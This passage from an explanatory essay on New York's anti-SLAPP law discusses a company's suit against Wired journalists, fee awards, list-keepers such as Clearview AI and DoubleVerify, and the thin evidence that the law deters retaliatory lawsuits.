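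Falsity is easier for the company to prove than actual malice, because its own staff can swear to how they used the database. Actual malice depends on what the journalists were thinking. The company argues that the journalists knew they had no basis for suggesting discrimination, because they called the purpose of the orientation labels "unclear" in the article. A judge could just as well read that word as an honest admission to readers. The company also relies on Shachtman's remark that he had heard of a separate database for security threats. This is its most useful evidence, but it matters less if readers understood the article to be about publicity. The company's denials after 9 July cannot show what the journalists believed that day, although they might matter for the later broadcasts.

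At this early stage the company would not need "clear and convincing" evidence of malice, as it would at trial. Two New York appeal courts have refused to apply that standard to the motion, in *Zeitlin v. Cohan* and *Vitagliano v. Weiner* (2025, reproduced on FindLaw). Claims based on what a statement implies still often fail. In *Bobulinski v. Tarlov* (2024), the federal judge J. Paul Oetken dismissed such a claim against the television commentator Jessica Tarlov and applied New York's mandatory rule on legal fees.

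In its second claim, tortious interference, the company alleges that the journalists induced an employee to break a contract. It says that Shachtman's source in its security operation was bound by confidentiality rules, and that *Wired* should have known this because one set of those rules is on the company's investor website.

Donald Trump made a similar claim against *The New York Times* over tax records that reporters obtained from his niece. Judge Robert Reed dismissed it in May 2023 because the state constitution protected the journalists' conduct, as CNN (2023) reported. He later ordered Trump to pay $392,638 in legal fees, according to Fortune (2024). Reed's decision is the closest precedent for the *Wired* case, though it does not bind the judge there.

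The Freedom of the Press Foundation warns that claims like this one discourage investigative reporting and risk exposing confidential sources, even when courts reject them. Its example is CBS's *60 Minutes*, which held back an interview with the tobacco whistleblower Jeffrey Wigand in the 1990s because the network's lawyers feared the same kind of suit. The foundation is not neutral, and discloses that one of the defendants, *Wired*'s editorial director Katie Drummond, sits on its board.

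The company says in its complaint that it will demand the journalists' communications with their sources. If *Wired* files an anti-SLAPP motion, the company plans to use an exception that lets a judge allow specified evidence-gathering when a plaintiff cannot otherwise get facts essential to its case. The judge can refuse, and New York law also protects journalists from having to reveal confidential sources. The employee is more exposed than the reporters, because the company can search its own email and access records without a judge's permission.

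### What the critic still pays

Even a critic who wins has to pay her lawyers first. Suppose a motion costs a blogger $80,000 and she has a 90% chance of winning it. The rule on fees cuts her expected cost to $8,000, but she still has to find the $80,000. Trump sued the *Times* in 2021, and the judge did not fix the amount he owed until January 2024. A national newspaper can wait that long to be repaid, but a blogger may prefer to delete the article. For people without savings, the most useful effect of a mandatory award is probably that some lawyers may agree to be paid only from the fees they recover.

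The deterrent for a large company is small. Madison Square Garden Entertainment had revenue of more than $900 million in the year to June 2025, so an award the size of Trump's would equal about four hours of its revenue. A critic can also sue for punitive damages, but must show that the plaintiff's sole purpose was to harass, intimidate, punish or maliciously inhibit free speech, according to FindLaw's *Actions involving public petition and participation*. A company with a genuine complaint about even one headline would probably not have to pay them.

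### Critics whom nobody sues

Anti-SLAPP law would have helped the Garden's banned lawyers if the company had sued them. In the Black case, the financier Leon Black sued the law firm Wigdor and others for malicious prosecution over an earlier lawsuit against him. The appeal judges held that bringing a lawsuit is protected petitioning, dismissed Black's claim and awarded the defendants their legal fees.

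If the Garden had sued Larry Hutcher's firm for representing ticket resellers, the firm could have used the same rule. The company cancelled his season tickets instead, so the rule did not apply. New York's law covers only a "claim", meaning a lawsuit or another court filing that asks for relief. It does not apply when a guard turns a lawyer away, an employer dismisses a critic or a press officer opens a file on activists. A lawyer's letter threatening to sue is not a claim either, so the law does not help a critic who gives in before a lawsuit is filed.

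Excluding a critic is also a far cheaper way to punish him than suing. In the earlier example, the theatre could list, identify and remove its reviewer for $31, not counting any penalty, whereas a defamation suit might cost it several hundred thousand dollars. Stronger anti-SLAPP laws may therefore lead some owners to bar critics instead of suing them, although nobody seems to have measured this.

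### When the list-keeper uses the law

People on a list sometimes sue its keeper, who can then file an anti-SLAPP motion. In *Renderos v. Clearview AI*, filed in California in 2021, four activists and two immigrant-rights groups argued that the face-search company had collected images of their faces without permission and that the threat of identification discouraged them from criticising the police and immigration authorities. Clearview asked the court to strike out the suit under the state's anti-SLAPP law, arguing that its database was protected expression. A trial judge refused in 2022, without deciding whether the database was lawful.

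In *FilmOn v. DoubleVerify* (2019), the California Supreme Court held that the anti-SLAPP law did not protect confidential reports that DoubleVerify sold to advertisers. The reports labelled websites that carried pirated or adult material so that clients could avoid them, and one of the websites, FilmOn, sued over its labels. The court reasoned that DoubleVerify wrote the reports for profit, shared them only with paying clients, and was not trying to take part in public discussion. A firm that sold employers a secret list of union organisers would face the same objection. The British builders' index, which subscribers consulted by telephone, would have had an even weaker claim to protection.

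A website that publishes names publicly has a much better chance, because its operators can argue that they are contributing to a public debate. The nearest New York example is "Shitty Media Men", a spreadsheet that the writer Moira Donegan put online in 2017 so that women could anonymously warn one another about men in publishing. Stephen Elliott, a writer who appeared on it and denied the accusations, sued her in federal court in 2018. In June 2020 the judge let the case continue, holding that he was not a public figure and so did not have to show actual malice. Months later New York extended the malice requirement to everyone who sues over public matters, so the same suit would be much harder to win today. Elliott and Donegan settled in 2023, and she reportedly paid him a six-figure sum.

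That rule disadvantages private people who appear on a list by mistake. For example, a campaign website might confuse a teacher with a namesake who praised a murder, because its operator was careless but believed the entry. She could win in California by proving that he was careless, but in New York she has to show that he knew of the mistake or recklessly ignored it, usually without seeing his emails. If she fails at the first stage, she has to pay his lawyers. Sending him proof of the mistake as soon as she found it would help her, because he could hardly claim to believe the entry if he published it again.

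Lewis and White (2026), in *New York's Anti-SLAPP Act*, make a general version of this complaint. They are lawyers who represent, among others, people who say they have been falsely accused. They argue that the law forces plaintiffs with honest claims to give up or risk ruin, and that it favours large media companies over individuals. They also object that judges award fees whenever a plaintiff loses the motion, although the legislature's supporting papers referred to suits brought in bad faith. The judges are following the text, which requires only that the suit lacked a substantial basis. Lewis and White have the stronger argument on the malice rule, since California protects speakers with an early motion and automatic fees without requiring private people to prove malice.

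Lewis and White add that plaintiffs who can sue in federal court now do so, because federal judges are unlikely to apply the procedural parts of New York's law. The Garden did not have that choice, because a dispute under state law generally reaches federal court only if the two sides are citizens of different states, and the Garden's companies and the people and firms they are suing are all based in New York.

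### Whether the laws reduce retaliatory lawsuits

There is little good evidence on whether anti-SLAPP laws reduce retaliatory suits. The best-known research predates most of these laws. In the 1980s the sociologist Penelope Canan and the law professor George Pring, who coined the term SLAPP, collected 228 American cases and found that the people sued eventually won about three-quarters of them. Although their sample was not designed to test the effect of a law, it suggests that the main harm was the time and money defendants spent before they won, which early dismissal and fee awards are meant to reduce.

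Later counts cannot show an effect either. The Coalition Against SLAPPs in Europe, an alliance of campaign groups, recorded more than 1,000 cases from 2010 to 2023. That total depends on how many defendants report their cases and on how the coalition defines a SLAPP, and it leaves out any suits that a law deterred.

A better study would compare the number of defamation suits filed each year in states that strengthened their laws with the number in states that did not, before and after the change. New York's 2020 amendment would suit this design if the researchers also counted federal cases, since some plaintiffs may have sued in federal court instead. They would still need to judge how many of the suits that were never filed had merit. Lewis and White fear that the law deters most defamation suits regardless of merit, but they give no figures.

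The richest plaintiffs do not seem to be easily deterred, though individual cases are poor evidence of how plaintiffs behave on average. Twenty months after Reed ordered him to pay the *Times*'s lawyers, Trump sued the newspaper again, for $15 billion, in a federal court in Florida. Dolan's companies sued Cityfile when New York's anti-SLAPP law was weak, and they sued *Wired* after the law was strengthened.
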